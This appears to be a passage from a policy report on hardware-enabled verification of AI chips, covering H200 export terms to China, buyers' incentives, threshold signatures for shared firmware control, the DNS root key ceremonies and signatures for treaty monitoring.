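Sampling works best against a state that needs thousands of compromised chips for a secret training run. It offers little protection when one compromised chip is enough, as it may be for someone trying to copy a powerful AI model out of a protected system. Aarne and Petrie would therefore also assign finished devices to customers at random. If a factory hid 1,000 compromised devices in its output, an attacker who bought 5% of that output would receive only about 50 of them.

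Aarne and Petrie think all these layers together would make a successful attack on production extremely difficult. Nobody has tested such a system on AI chips, and the observers would need access to some of the most secretive factories in the world.

### Cost, trade secrets and delay

The root of trust takes up very little space. Bryankel puts the complete Caliptra system at 1,640,145 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors, less than a hundredth of one percent of the 80 billion in an H100, not counting Caliptra's memory. Enclosures, inspections and duplicate parts would cost much more. Aarne and Petrie suggest that redundancy might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip, but they offer these figures as an illustration, not an estimate.

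Trade secrets may be a bigger obstacle. Because Caliptra sits inside a larger chip, inspectors who photographed it could also see parts of Nvidia's or Huawei's design. Foreign companies already have reason to be cautious. CSIS's *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China* describes how the Chinese government can use cybersecurity standards to push them into invasive checks of their products. A separate guarantee processor would be easier to inspect because its whole design could be public, and a different factory could make it. But it would be easier to remove or bypass than a block inside the AI chip, so its security would depend more on the enclosure.

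Export controls could also delay an exchange of parts. China requires a licence to export many security chips that perform encryption or manage keys, according to KPMG. A Chinese guarantee processor intended for American AI chips could need such a licence, which would let Beijing delay production of those AI chips.

Caliptra, led by four American companies, took about 16 months to get from version 0.5 to version 1.0, and its complete security system arrived only in autumn 2025, with version 2.1. Rival governments would probably take longer to agree on a hardware specification, and major changes to a chip usually take another two to three years. If the governments agreed at the end of 2028, the first chips built to the specification might not appear until 2030 or 2031. Common formats for signed statements and expected values could come sooner, because chips that already have a root of trust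 may need only new software or firmware to use them.

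## Would a rival accept verification features in exchange for chips?

Rival governments could take years to agree on a common design, but access to chips might give one of them a reason to accept verification sooner. Chinese companies want American AI chips that Washington restricts, and the US government could allow more sales if the chips had a security mechanism.

### A condition of sale and an exchange of duties

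Such an offer could be a condition of sale or an exchange of commitments. Under a condition of sale, the seller decides what the buyer must accept, and can later change the terms or stop selling. In an exchange of commitments, both governments make promises that neither can alter alone. For example, the buyer might let inspectors check its chips, while the seller guarantees a steady supply or opens some of its own data centres to the same checks.

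Suppose chips in a Shanghai data centre miss two location checks because of a network fault. If the checks were a condition of sale, BIS would decide whether this was a breach and could stop the next delivery. Under an exchange of duties, a joint panel from both countries might examine the fault first, and the seller would still owe the next delivery if the panel found no breach.

The main American proposals are conditions of sale. The Chip Security Act asks the Commerce Department for any recommendations on loosening export rules for chips with security mechanisms, and CSIS would give easier access to buyers who volunteer for checks. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, recommended building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the American lead in computing power. Gulf states may accept that limit,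 but China is trying to close the gap and would have much less reason to accept it.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed something closer to an exchange of duties, loosely inspired by the nuclear bargain in which states accept safeguards and receive civilian technology. Member states would regulate their own most advanced AI systems to prevent catastrophes. Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits, for example as cash, computing capacity or subsidised access to AI models. Members would also coordinate export controls so that states outside the agreement could not undercut it. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips.

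Under this plan, the United States too would have to regulate its AI companies to the common standard. International experts and other members would assess whether each state complied. O'Keefe also suggests procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". But the United States and its allies would form the core of the group because they control the chip supply, and a new member would have to accept much of what they had already built.

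O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join the agreement. He thinks China's absence would seriously weaken it if China built an independent chip industry. He also warns that a state could take shared chips or AI models and then abandon its promises. On-chip mechanisms might reduce that danger, but he calls them speculative and does not know how well they would withstand a determined state.

### The terms of the H200 sales

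The closest real case is from December 2025, when the United States decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers. The decision followed trade talks between the two governments, but the published terms are an American regulation. That month, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, both Democrats, asked to see the text of any agreement between the governments, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

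The regulation is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Since 15 January 2026, BIS has considered applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. To qualify, an exporter must meet conditions on the chip, the quantity and the buyer.

| Subject | Condition | Evidence |
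|---|---|---|
| Performance | Total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment |
| Volume | China and Macau receive no more than half as much computing power from a product as American customers have received | The exporter's shipment figures |
| American supply | The sales neither delay American orders nor take factory capacity from them | The exporter's certificate and supporting data |
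| End use | No military, military-intelligence or weapons use | The exporter's confirmation |
| Remote access | The buyer screens its customers and keeps out forbidden users | A description of the buyer's procedures and a list of certain foreign users |
| Site security | The buyer protects the building that holds the chips | The exporter's description |

If Nvidia had supplied one million H200s to American customers, the volume condition would allow at most 500,000 for China. A buyer that rents out its chips also needs BIS's agreement before passing the "weights" of a model trained on them (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a user the licence does not disclose.

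None of these conditions requires an on-chip verification feature. The laboratory confirms before export that the chip is no more powerful than the exporter claimed, but its test cannot show where the chip is or what it is computing after export. BIS says it will routinely confirm the exporter's statements by any methods it considers appropriate, which lets it investigate but does not require the chip to support location checks. Individual licences may contain further terms.

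The regulation also does not mention the 25% payment, although Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* describes it as one of the rule's conditions. The US government collects the money as an import duty. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains that TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and Nvidia brings them to the United States for testing, where the duty is due before they go on to China. The chips must take this route because the rule requires the laboratory to test them in the United States and because BIS still refuses, by default, shipments sent to China directly from other countries.

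Under the H200 terms, then, the buyer accepts paperwork and a higher price as conditions of sale. The paperwork may not have kept the chips from forbidden users. A Chinese university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American export blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. If that account is right, the seller has good reason to want stronger evidence about where its chips go.

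### What Washington approved and what arrived

Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under export-control law to release the AI chip licence records on 19 November 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that BIS approved 879,868 of them, about 26%. The total includes AMD's MI325X as well as the H200.

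Four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Tencent had 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. Business Today notes that only Tencent was on the list throughout the period. The Pentagon briefly listed the other three in February and relisted them in June. BIS approved everything Tencent, Baidu and BYD sought, but only about 8% of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba wanted.

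Far fewer chips reached their buyers. Nvidia had hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February. In May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the chip but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld reported.

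Sales then rose for one quarter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the three months to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), but she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

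Meanwhile, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to two unnamed sources in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. These figures are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost only $4,000. In late 2025, unofficial sellers in China were asking about $300,000 for a server with eight H200s, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips. This is a rough estimate, since a server contains other parts and unofficial prices differ from Nvidia's, but the quarter's licensed sales cannot account for most of the reported stockpile.

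### Chinese companies commented on the terms

Chinese buyers had some chance to influence the conditions. Four members of Congress questioned Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, in private on 2 December 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of his testimony, the Commerce Department sent Nvidia its proposed conditions in early 2026. Nvidia passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly Tencent and Baidu, which suggested edits. Kessler then asked Teter to explain the companies' position to American agencies on a call.

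The Straits Times reports that it is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of the edits. It is also unclear whether the draft concerned the January regulation or later conditions on particular licences. Either way, the Chinese companies could comment through an American supplier but could not block a condition, and their government had no formal role in the process.

The episode suggests that Chinese companies will discuss restrictions in detail if doing so may get them chips. It was also politically risky for American officials, because the disclosure added to complaints in Washington that the administration was lax about export controls. For an exchange of duties, governments would need to hold this kind of consultation with each other openly.

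### How Beijing responded

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to question it about possible backdoors in the H20, a weaker processor that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips.

An American proposal to require a tracking feature was enough to give Beijing grounds to question the H20, a chip already on sale, although nobody has publicly shown that it contained one. The regulator may also have wanted to steer buyers towards Chinese products. We cannot tell from its questions whether China would refuse a verification feature that its own experts had inspected, particularly if American chips had to carry the same one.

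Beijing managed H200 imports through the companies buying the chips. In December 2025, officials from two economic ministries met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked how many chips they wanted and what they would use them for. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that the officials considered requiring companies to buy Chinese accelerators as a condition of importing the H200.

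By July 2026 officials had told companies that they could buy limited numbers of the chips for training AI models, according to The Information. The total might be fewer than 200,000, less than a quarter of what Washington had approved. Beijing wanted the companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

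The H200 carried no new tracking requirement, so Beijing's reluctance must have had other causes as well. President Trump had said the sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, which gave Beijing a reason not to accept large numbers of H200s. But China has not rejected American chips altogether. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, which American rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

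### When would a buyer accept?

A simple example shows how the buyer's choice depends on its alternatives. Let *F* be what it gains from foreign chips, *M* what it loses by accepting monitoring, and *D* what it could gain from domestic chips instead. It accepts if

*F* − *M* > *D*.

Suppose foreign chips are worth 100 to the buyer, monitoring reduces that value by 20, and domestic chips are worth 60. The buyer accepts, because 80 is more than 60. If domestic chips improve and their value, *D*, rises to 85, the buyer refuses. The seller could change that by reducing the loss from monitoring to less than 15, perhaps by checking only whether a chip is in a permitted region and keeping its exact address private.

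Reciprocity, which a condition of sale does not offer, could also change the result. If the seller let the buyer check chips in the seller's own country, and the buyer valued that information at 15, the bargain would be worth 100 − 20 + 15 = 95 to the buyer. The buyer would accept it even with a domestic alternative worth 85.

The buyer must also consider whether the seller will keep its word. Suppose that a buyer which relied on foreign chips and then lost them would be left with only 30, because its own industry had fallen behind in the meantime. If *p* is the probability of a cut-off, the average value of accepting is

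80 × (1 − *p*) + 30 × *p* = 80 − 50*p*.

If the domestic alternative is worth 60, the buyer should refuse when it thinks the chance of a cut-off is more than 40%, even though the foreign chips are better and it could tolerate the monitoring.

These numbers are invented, and a real government can combine sources, importing some foreign chips for the hardest work while reserving most of the market for domestic producers. China's reported limits on the H200 look much like this strategy. Its government may also judge the choice differently from its companies. Alibaba needs computing power now, while Beijing can accept a few years of shortage if it expects a stronger chip industry afterwards.

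### How good is the Chinese alternative?

Chinese alternatives had still not matched the H200's capabilities in November 2026, according to CNA, and prices support that assessment. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. Buyers would be unlikely to pay such prices if domestic chips could do the same work, though Beijing's import limits also contributed to the shortage.

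Estimates of Chinese production are less certain. California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China* describes a projection by Chris McGuire, the former American official whose comparison with Huawei is cited by supporters of the Chip Security Act. Using what he called "very aggressive assumptions", he supposed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, and concluded that this would still not be enough. His 2025 figure was double the highest public estimate. The later figures are also assumptions and do not show how many chips Huawei has actually made in 2026.

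The quality of Huawei's chips depends partly on who manufactures them. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, argued in December 2025 that Huawei owed its recent gains to parts obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. He expected its next chip to be worse because it would depend on Chinese factories alone, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. McGuire and Moolenaar both favour strict controls, and their forecasts support that policy. Tom's Hardware reported more favourably that month that Huawei's Ascend 910C still trailed Nvidia's chips, but that buyers increasingly saw it as good enough for national and commercial use and Huawei's manufacturers were producing fewer defective chips.

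In the example's terms, China's domestic option is probably still worth less than unrestricted access to American chips. But the United States has not offered unrestricted access, and by late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest products. Beijing has therefore been comparing its own chips with a limited supply of older American chips that the United States could cut off at any time.

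### Are export controls a good bargaining asset?

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that chip controls cannot give Washington lasting power over Chinese AI. Smugglers already evade them through other countries. Developers can also get more from the same hardware, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it released a strong model at a much lower price than its American competitors. And a country can benefit from AI without the most powerful chips by spreading smaller models through its economy.

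If this is right, an offer to relax the controls is worth less each year. Chatham House adds that erratic American policy makes planning difficult even for allies. It proposes instead that allies jointly govern AI at several levels, including cloud access and the use of finished models.

American supporters of chip controls disagree about how much the controls achieve. In April 2026, after a classified briefing, House Intelligence Committee chairman Rick Crawford and Mast said in a statement that controls on chips and chipmaking machines had strengthened the American advantage (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). Outsiders cannot check the classified evidence, and both men want stricter rules. Moolenaar answers the argument from efficiency by saying that total computing power will continue to drive progress. Better software helps a company with few chips, but its competitors can use similar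 methods on many more chips.

Chatham House concedes that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. These companies sought 3.4 million chips, and server prices tripled, which suggests that relief from the limits is still worth a lot to them. Chatham House makes a stronger case that relief will become less valuable over time. That would be a reason to use the controls in a bargain soon, and to seek something that would last after the controls stopped being effective, such as shared inspection rules or a common specification. But a state that expects to have good domestic chips in three years has reason to wait before accepting permanent duties.

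The H200 sales are a limited test of this leverage because Washington asked China for money and paperwork, not for joint verification. Beijing's refusal of most of the chips shows that access to an older processor did not outweigh its concerns about dependence. The refusal leaves open how Beijing would respond to an offer of newer chips, a guaranteed supply and checks that applied to both countries.

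### What would make the promise credible?

American policy has changed too often for China to rely on a promise of supply alone. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that a new licence requirement for the H20 would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The government approved H20 sales later that year and then allowed sales of the more powerful H200, but within a year Congress was considering a ban on such sales.

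BIS can also change the H200 terms quickly. It issued the January rule without first asking for public comments and put it into effect on the day of publication. The rule lets BIS disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason", after which an exporter using that laboratory loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another. These powers help BIS deal with a dishonest laboratory, but they would make it hard for a rival to rely on a promise made under the same terms.

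A promise written into American law would be harder for a president to abandon, but the current bills would mostly restrict the president's power to sell chips. The AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 2 in January 2026, would require licences for chips above one performance threshold and ban sales of chips above a higher threshold to countries of concern. Congress could also block a licence by joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, objected that the bill would reduce the president's flexibility.

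The Act would write security requirements from the H200 rule into law, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). That could make the terms steadier in one respect, but a Chinese buyer that met all the requirements could still lose its chips to a vote in Congress. The Business Times describes the wider group of chip bills as a way to stop a future president from trading the controls away. The bills would strengthen an American threat to withhold chips but weaken an offer to supply them. To make such an offer credible, Congress would have to approve the bargain and limit the grounds on which it or the executive branch could stop deliveries.

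The two sides could also trade in stages, so that each had to trust the other less. Suppose the United States agreed to supply 100,000 chips in ten lots of 10,000. China would receive each new lot after joint inspectors had confirmed the location of the previous one. If China hid the first lot, the United States would lose control of 10,000 chips but could keep the other 90,000. If the United States stopped supplying chips without cause, China could end the inspections.

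This arrangement would be weaker after the tenth lot, because China would have less to lose by expelling the inspectors. The seller would need to keep offering something, such as repairs, firmware updates or access to newer chips. The United States could also deposit its duties from the sales, about $600 million at 25% of $2.4 billion, in an account outside its control. An agreed panel could then award the money to China after an unjustified cut-off. The panel's independence would matter more than the size of the deposit, since a seller that judged its own conduct would never have to pay.

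A kill switch would let the seller disable chips it had already delivered, which might address O'Keefe's worry about a state that keeps the benefits and abandons its promises. But it would also make a cut-off much more damaging for the buyer, because chips it already owned could stop working. China would therefore want proof that the mechanism could report on a chip but not disable it, and a say over later firmware that might add the ability to disable it.

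## How could several states hold the keys together?

Giving China a say over firmware updates would have little effect if Nvidia alone could sign them, because a chip installs any update that carries a valid signature. If the chip accepted only updates that several states had signed, no single company or government could change the chip's behaviour.

### Which keys matter?

A verification system for AI chips could use five kinds of key, and sole control of each gives its holder a different power.

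| Key | Purpose | What a sole holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Device key | Signs one chip's statements | Answer as that chip from somewhere else |
| Certificate key | Confirms that a device key belongs to a real chip | Certify chips that do not exist, or refuse to certify a rival's |
| Firmware key | Approves the code a chip runs | Install code that sends false reports, leaks data or stops the chip |
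| Licence key | Signs a permit without which a chip will not run | Shut down a chosen owner's chips by withholding permits |
| Registry key | Signs the current list of chips | Add or delete chips, or give different states different lists |

Device keys are unsuitable for sharing because each must stay inside one chip and sign whenever a server sends a challenge. States could share control of the other four.

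A system that only reports on chips would not need a licence key, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie, explains why states might want one. A government could hide chips by claiming to have lost them, and other states could respond by refusing to license the missing chips. But whoever controlled the licences could also shut down the chips of a company they disliked.

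### How a threshold signature works

A threshold signature is valid only if at least *k* of *n* keyholders take part. Suppose three states want any two of them to be able to sign. They hide the secret key, say 7, in the equation of a line, *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Each state receives the line's height at a different point: 10 at *x* = 1, 13 at *x* = 2, and 16 at *x* = 3. Two points determine a line, so any two states could work out its height at *x* = 0, which is the key. One state alone could not, because countless lines pass through a single point. For a larger *k*, the states use a curve that takes *k* points to determine.

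The states can sign without ever putting the key together. The first two shares give the key as 2 × 10 − 13. If *h* is a value calculated from the message, one state computes 10*h*, the other computes 13*h*, and anyone can combine the results:

2 × 10*h* − 13*h* = 7*h*.

This is the signature the whole key would have produced. In a real system the numbers are enormous and *h* is a point on an elliptic curve, so nobody can feasibly compute the key from 7*h*.

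In a simpler method, each state has its own complete key, and the chip counts the valid signatures. Everyone can then see which states signed. But each chip must store every state's public key, so admitting a new member means updating every chip.

With either method, any *k* holders can approve an update, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it. In a 4-of-5 system, two holders can block an update, but one cannot. To forge an approval, a thief must steal at least four keys. If the chance of stealing each key is 5%, and the thefts are independent, the chance of forgery is

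5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00003,

or 0.003%. If each holder is available 95% of the time, the chance that at least four can sign is

0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 0.977.

| Signatures needed | Fewest holders who can block | Chance of forgery | Chance that enough holders are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single key | 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 23% | over 99.99% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
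| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.003% | 97.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 77% |

A 4-of-5 system is therefore both safer and more available than a single key, as long as the risks are independent. If all five states bought the same signing equipment, and a flaw in it had a 1% chance of exposing every key, the risk of forgery would be at least 1%, over 300 times the figure in the table.

The calculation also leaves out alliances. If the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and China each held one key in a 4-of-5 system, the four allies could rewrite the firmware in China's chips. China would be safer with two of six votes and a threshold of five, because the allies' four votes would not be enough. To block a change alone, a state needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes, one more than Aarne and Petrie say. Their formula gives one vote in a 4-of-5 system, but the other four states could still approve the change.

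### How flexHEG would use shared keys

In a flexHEG device, the guarantee processor would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and its memory. It could sign claims about the chip's work without revealing the details, for example that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip's circuits. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* specifies that this tamper response must be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

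The firmware in the guarantee processor determines what the device can report and, if states choose, which computations it will block. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that most consumer devices accept firmware signed with the manufacturer's key. An internationally governed flexHEG device would accept an update only if all participating states, or a large majority, had signed it.

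Shared keys matter most if the device enforces rules. For example, it might block chips from training a model above a certain size until the model had passed safety checks. A state could not escape these rules by leaving the agreement, because it could not rewrite the firmware alone. It could still start making chips without the device, but that would take time and give the others a chance to react. If the device only verifies, a state that breaks the agreement can still use its chips, and the others must respond by other means.

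### Rules for changing the rules

The basic version in Aarne and Petrie's appendix requires every "approver" to sign each update. The approvers would be a few major states or blocs, and smaller states could share one key. No government could then change the rules to harm another approver, because that approver would refuse to sign. But a new safety rule would also need the consent of whichever approver worried least about the danger, and each additional approver would slow agreement.

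A supermajority rule would prevent any single state from vetoing decisions. States could have different numbers of votes, and large companies might even bargain for some. But a coalition could target a minority, for example by slowing down a type of chip used mainly in one country. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to protect themselves, which would restore their vetoes.

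Even after an update is approved, a state could keep its own chips on the old firmware while it waited for its rivals to install the stricter version. To prevent this, each version would expire, perhaps after three months, and a device would lock if its owner had not installed a newer one. Early versions might last only a month so that engineers could fix faults quickly.

Expiry creates the most serious deadlock. Suppose version 12 expires on 31 March, and one of five approvers refuses to sign version 13 until the others make an unrelated trade concession. If every approver must sign, all the chips stop on 1 April. A state that had secretly found a way around the locks would gain the most from refusing, because only its rivals' chips would stop.

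The states could reduce this danger by making it easier to extend an old version than to approve a new one. If any three of the five could extend version 12, no single state could shut down the chips, although three together still could.

Extensions also give states a way to cheat. Suppose all five states sign a stricter version 13, but any one of them can extend version 12. One state could secretly sign an extension and keep running a hidden data centre under the old rules, because the chips there could not detect that version 13 existed. If an extension needed three signatures, a state could not do this without two others agreeing to cheat as well.

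If *a* of the *n* key holders sign one update and *b* sign a conflicting one, at least *a* + *b* − *n* must have signed both. When an update needs signatures from four of five holders, two conflicting updates could be approved only if at least three holders signed both. *Asynchronous Reconfiguration with Byzantine Failures* (2020), a computer science paper on networks with dishonest members, uses this overlap to prevent conflicting decisions. Each honest holder keeps a permanent record of what it has signed and refuses to sign anything that conflicts with it.

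This refusal can deadlock a vote. If three states sign one draft and two sign another, neither draft has the four signatures it needs, and honest states that have signed one cannot then sign the other. The states would need to agree on one text before anyone signed. The overlap rule also assumes a fixed membership, so they would need a separate procedure for admitting or removing a keyholder.

Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a guarantee processor that numbers every approval and will not sign conflicting ones, though they leave the details to further research. Such a device might also help a state prove that it has not secretly approved other updates. A signature on one update cannot show this, and according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proof would probably require evidence from every device that holds the state's key.

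A baseline ruleset would make deadlock less harmful. A device with expired firmware would return to a restricted mode instead of locking. Small groups of chips could run any program, and large data centres could keep running models the approvers had already accepted as safe. Frontier research would stop, but many ordinary services could continue. Aarne and Petrie consider whether any major state should be able to stop this research, since the consequences could affect everyone. They think that major states would probably not accept an indefinite halt and that the baseline would be very hard to build into early devices.

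States might also want to limit what future rules can do. They could ban rules that favour one country, but such a ban would be difficult to define precisely enough for a chip to apply. A "ratchet", under which the rules can only become more permissive, would be easier to build because owners could decline any update that restricted them. It would protect owners from new demands, but approvers could not tighten the rules after discovering a danger or force owners to fix a security flaw.

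Operating licences could use a much lower threshold than firmware. If a licence from any one of five major states were enough, all five would have to refuse before a chip stopped working, which would protect owners from a politically motivated cut-off. But any one of the five could also license smuggled chips, and a thief would need to steal only one key.

### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System, which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers, already uses shared control. A root key at the top of the system signs a working key, which signs the system's top-level data. Devices can then check that nobody has altered the data. According to *Inside the Room* by ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates the system, criminals could redirect users to malicious sites if this failed.

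IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, sets the custody rules in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). Three of seven "crypto officers" must take part to switch on the machine that holds the root key. The officers come from separate organisations and cannot be affiliated with ICANN, which operates the key, or with Verisign, the American company that maintains the root data. Recovering the key that protects the backups takes five of seven shares, and their holders must prove once a year that they still have them.

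The holders usually meet four times a year, and each ceremony authorises working keys for a three-month period, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a keyholder describes checking the seals and serial numbers on tamper-evident bags. He holds the physical key to an inner box, and others hold the keys to the safes around it. IANA also publishes the records, and its *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the script, the machine logs and footage from three cameras for the ceremony of 12 August 2026. States that hold no chip key could check a similar record.

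The cards that activate the machine all have the same published PIN, 11223344, so security depends on physical custody, not a secret code. As with flexHEG firmware, the signatures expire. Each normally lasts at most 21 days, and the ceremonies produce enough for the months ahead.

Each machine in this system holds the complete root key, and the officers' cards only unlock it, so the system does not use a true threshold signature. Anyone who extracted the key could sign without the officers.

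The officers do not have a firm veto either. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows the operator to drill open their deposit boxes if they cannot attend and the signatures are about to expire. The operator may also create a temporary key outside the secure sites, or store extra signatures in advance if it expects a long disruption. These powers make sense for the internet, where everyone wants the service to continue.

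Rival states would find this arrangement harder to accept. Both secure sites are in the United States, one in El Segundo, California, and the other in Culpeper, Virginia, where the operator held IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026). The emergency procedure is meant for absent officers, but staff could also drill open the box of an officer who refused to take part. If a chip agreement copied this arrangement, American staff could override a Chinese veto in the same way. A true threshold signature, with a share of the key in each country, would prevent that. The states would then need to agree on how to replace lost shares, because nobody could recover them by drilling open a box.

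The root key shows that a government can give up oversight without replacing the technology. In 2010 the operator managed the keys according to US Commerce Department requirements (Ljunggren, Okubo and colleagues, 2010, *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator*). The department gave up its oversight in 2016, and the operator now works under a contract with ICANN. But control passed to a private organisation, and the keyholders are independent experts, not representatives of rival states.

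Replacing the DNS root key takes about two years, because devices around the world must receive the new key before the old one is retired. According to a schedule presented at DNS-OARC, a forum for domain-name operators, the new key entered the system in January 2025 and was to start signing in October 2026, and the old key was to be revoked in January 2027. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends), written near the end of the process, reports that it had gone smoothly. At the August ceremony, the operator prepared signatures for going ahead with the change, postponing it or reversing it. States sharing a firmware key could similarly sign an emergency extension before a dispute began.

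### Signatures that rivals can trust

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on a system for states that expected each other to cheat. It was for sensors, such as seismometers, that one country places in another to check treaty compliance. The host country wants to read all the data that leaves its territory, in case the sensor is also spying. The monitoring country wants proof that the host has not changed the readings.

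Encrypting the sensor's data would satisfy the monitor, but the host could not read the data. The sensor could instead send readable data with a code calculated from a secret key. But the monitor would need that key to check the code, so it could also forge a reading and accuse the host of a violation, and a neutral country could not tell which of them was lying.

Simmons's solution, in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), was to combine two or more authentication channels, with each party contributing its own. Suppose an American unit and a Soviet unit each sign the same earthquake reading, and each country trusts its own unit to protect its key. A forger would need both keys, so neither country could fabricate a reading alone. Both countries could read the data, and a neutral country could rely on it unless it suspected the two of working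 together.

Chip 4711 in Lisbon could use the same approach. An American unit and a Chinese unit inside the enclosure could each sign the chip's replies, and a reply would count only if both had signed it. These units would not need the power to stop the chip, unlike paired guarantee processors that lock the device when they disagree.

Simmons assumed that the sensor was trustworthy and that cheating could occur only in the handling of its data. Sandia engineers later tried to protect the device as well. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz 2019) describes a monitoring unit that signs data at the source and numbers each message, so a gap in the numbers would reveal a missing message. The unit's enclosure destroys the signing key if it detects tampering, much as a flexHEG enclosure would.

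#### Messages hidden in signatures

Signatures can also carry secret messages. In 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts the discovery that the signatures the Soviets would have required could hide extra information.

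Many signature methods use a random number, so the same message has many valid signatures. A rigged device can keep generating signatures until one ends with the digits it is meant to leak. Hiding ten binary digits, enough to identify one silo in 1,000, would take about 1,024 attempts on average. The first version of this trick could hide only a couple of binary digits, but later ones could hide a couple of hundred.

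ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that the US National Security Agency thought the trick would be easy to prevent in practice. It also mentions a reader who doubted Simmons's account of the missile negotiations, but the mathematical problem is real even if his account is wrong. An AI chip that was supposed to report only its country could hide its exact address in the signature. States could prevent this by choosing a method that allows only one valid signature for each message, such as the one in the 7*h* example.

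### Who should hold the keys?

Under joint custody, each state keeps its key or share on its own territory. No host government can seize enough of them to sign alone, and a state that leaves the agreement cannot take control of the system with it. The main drawback is delay, because every firmware update needs several governments to act.

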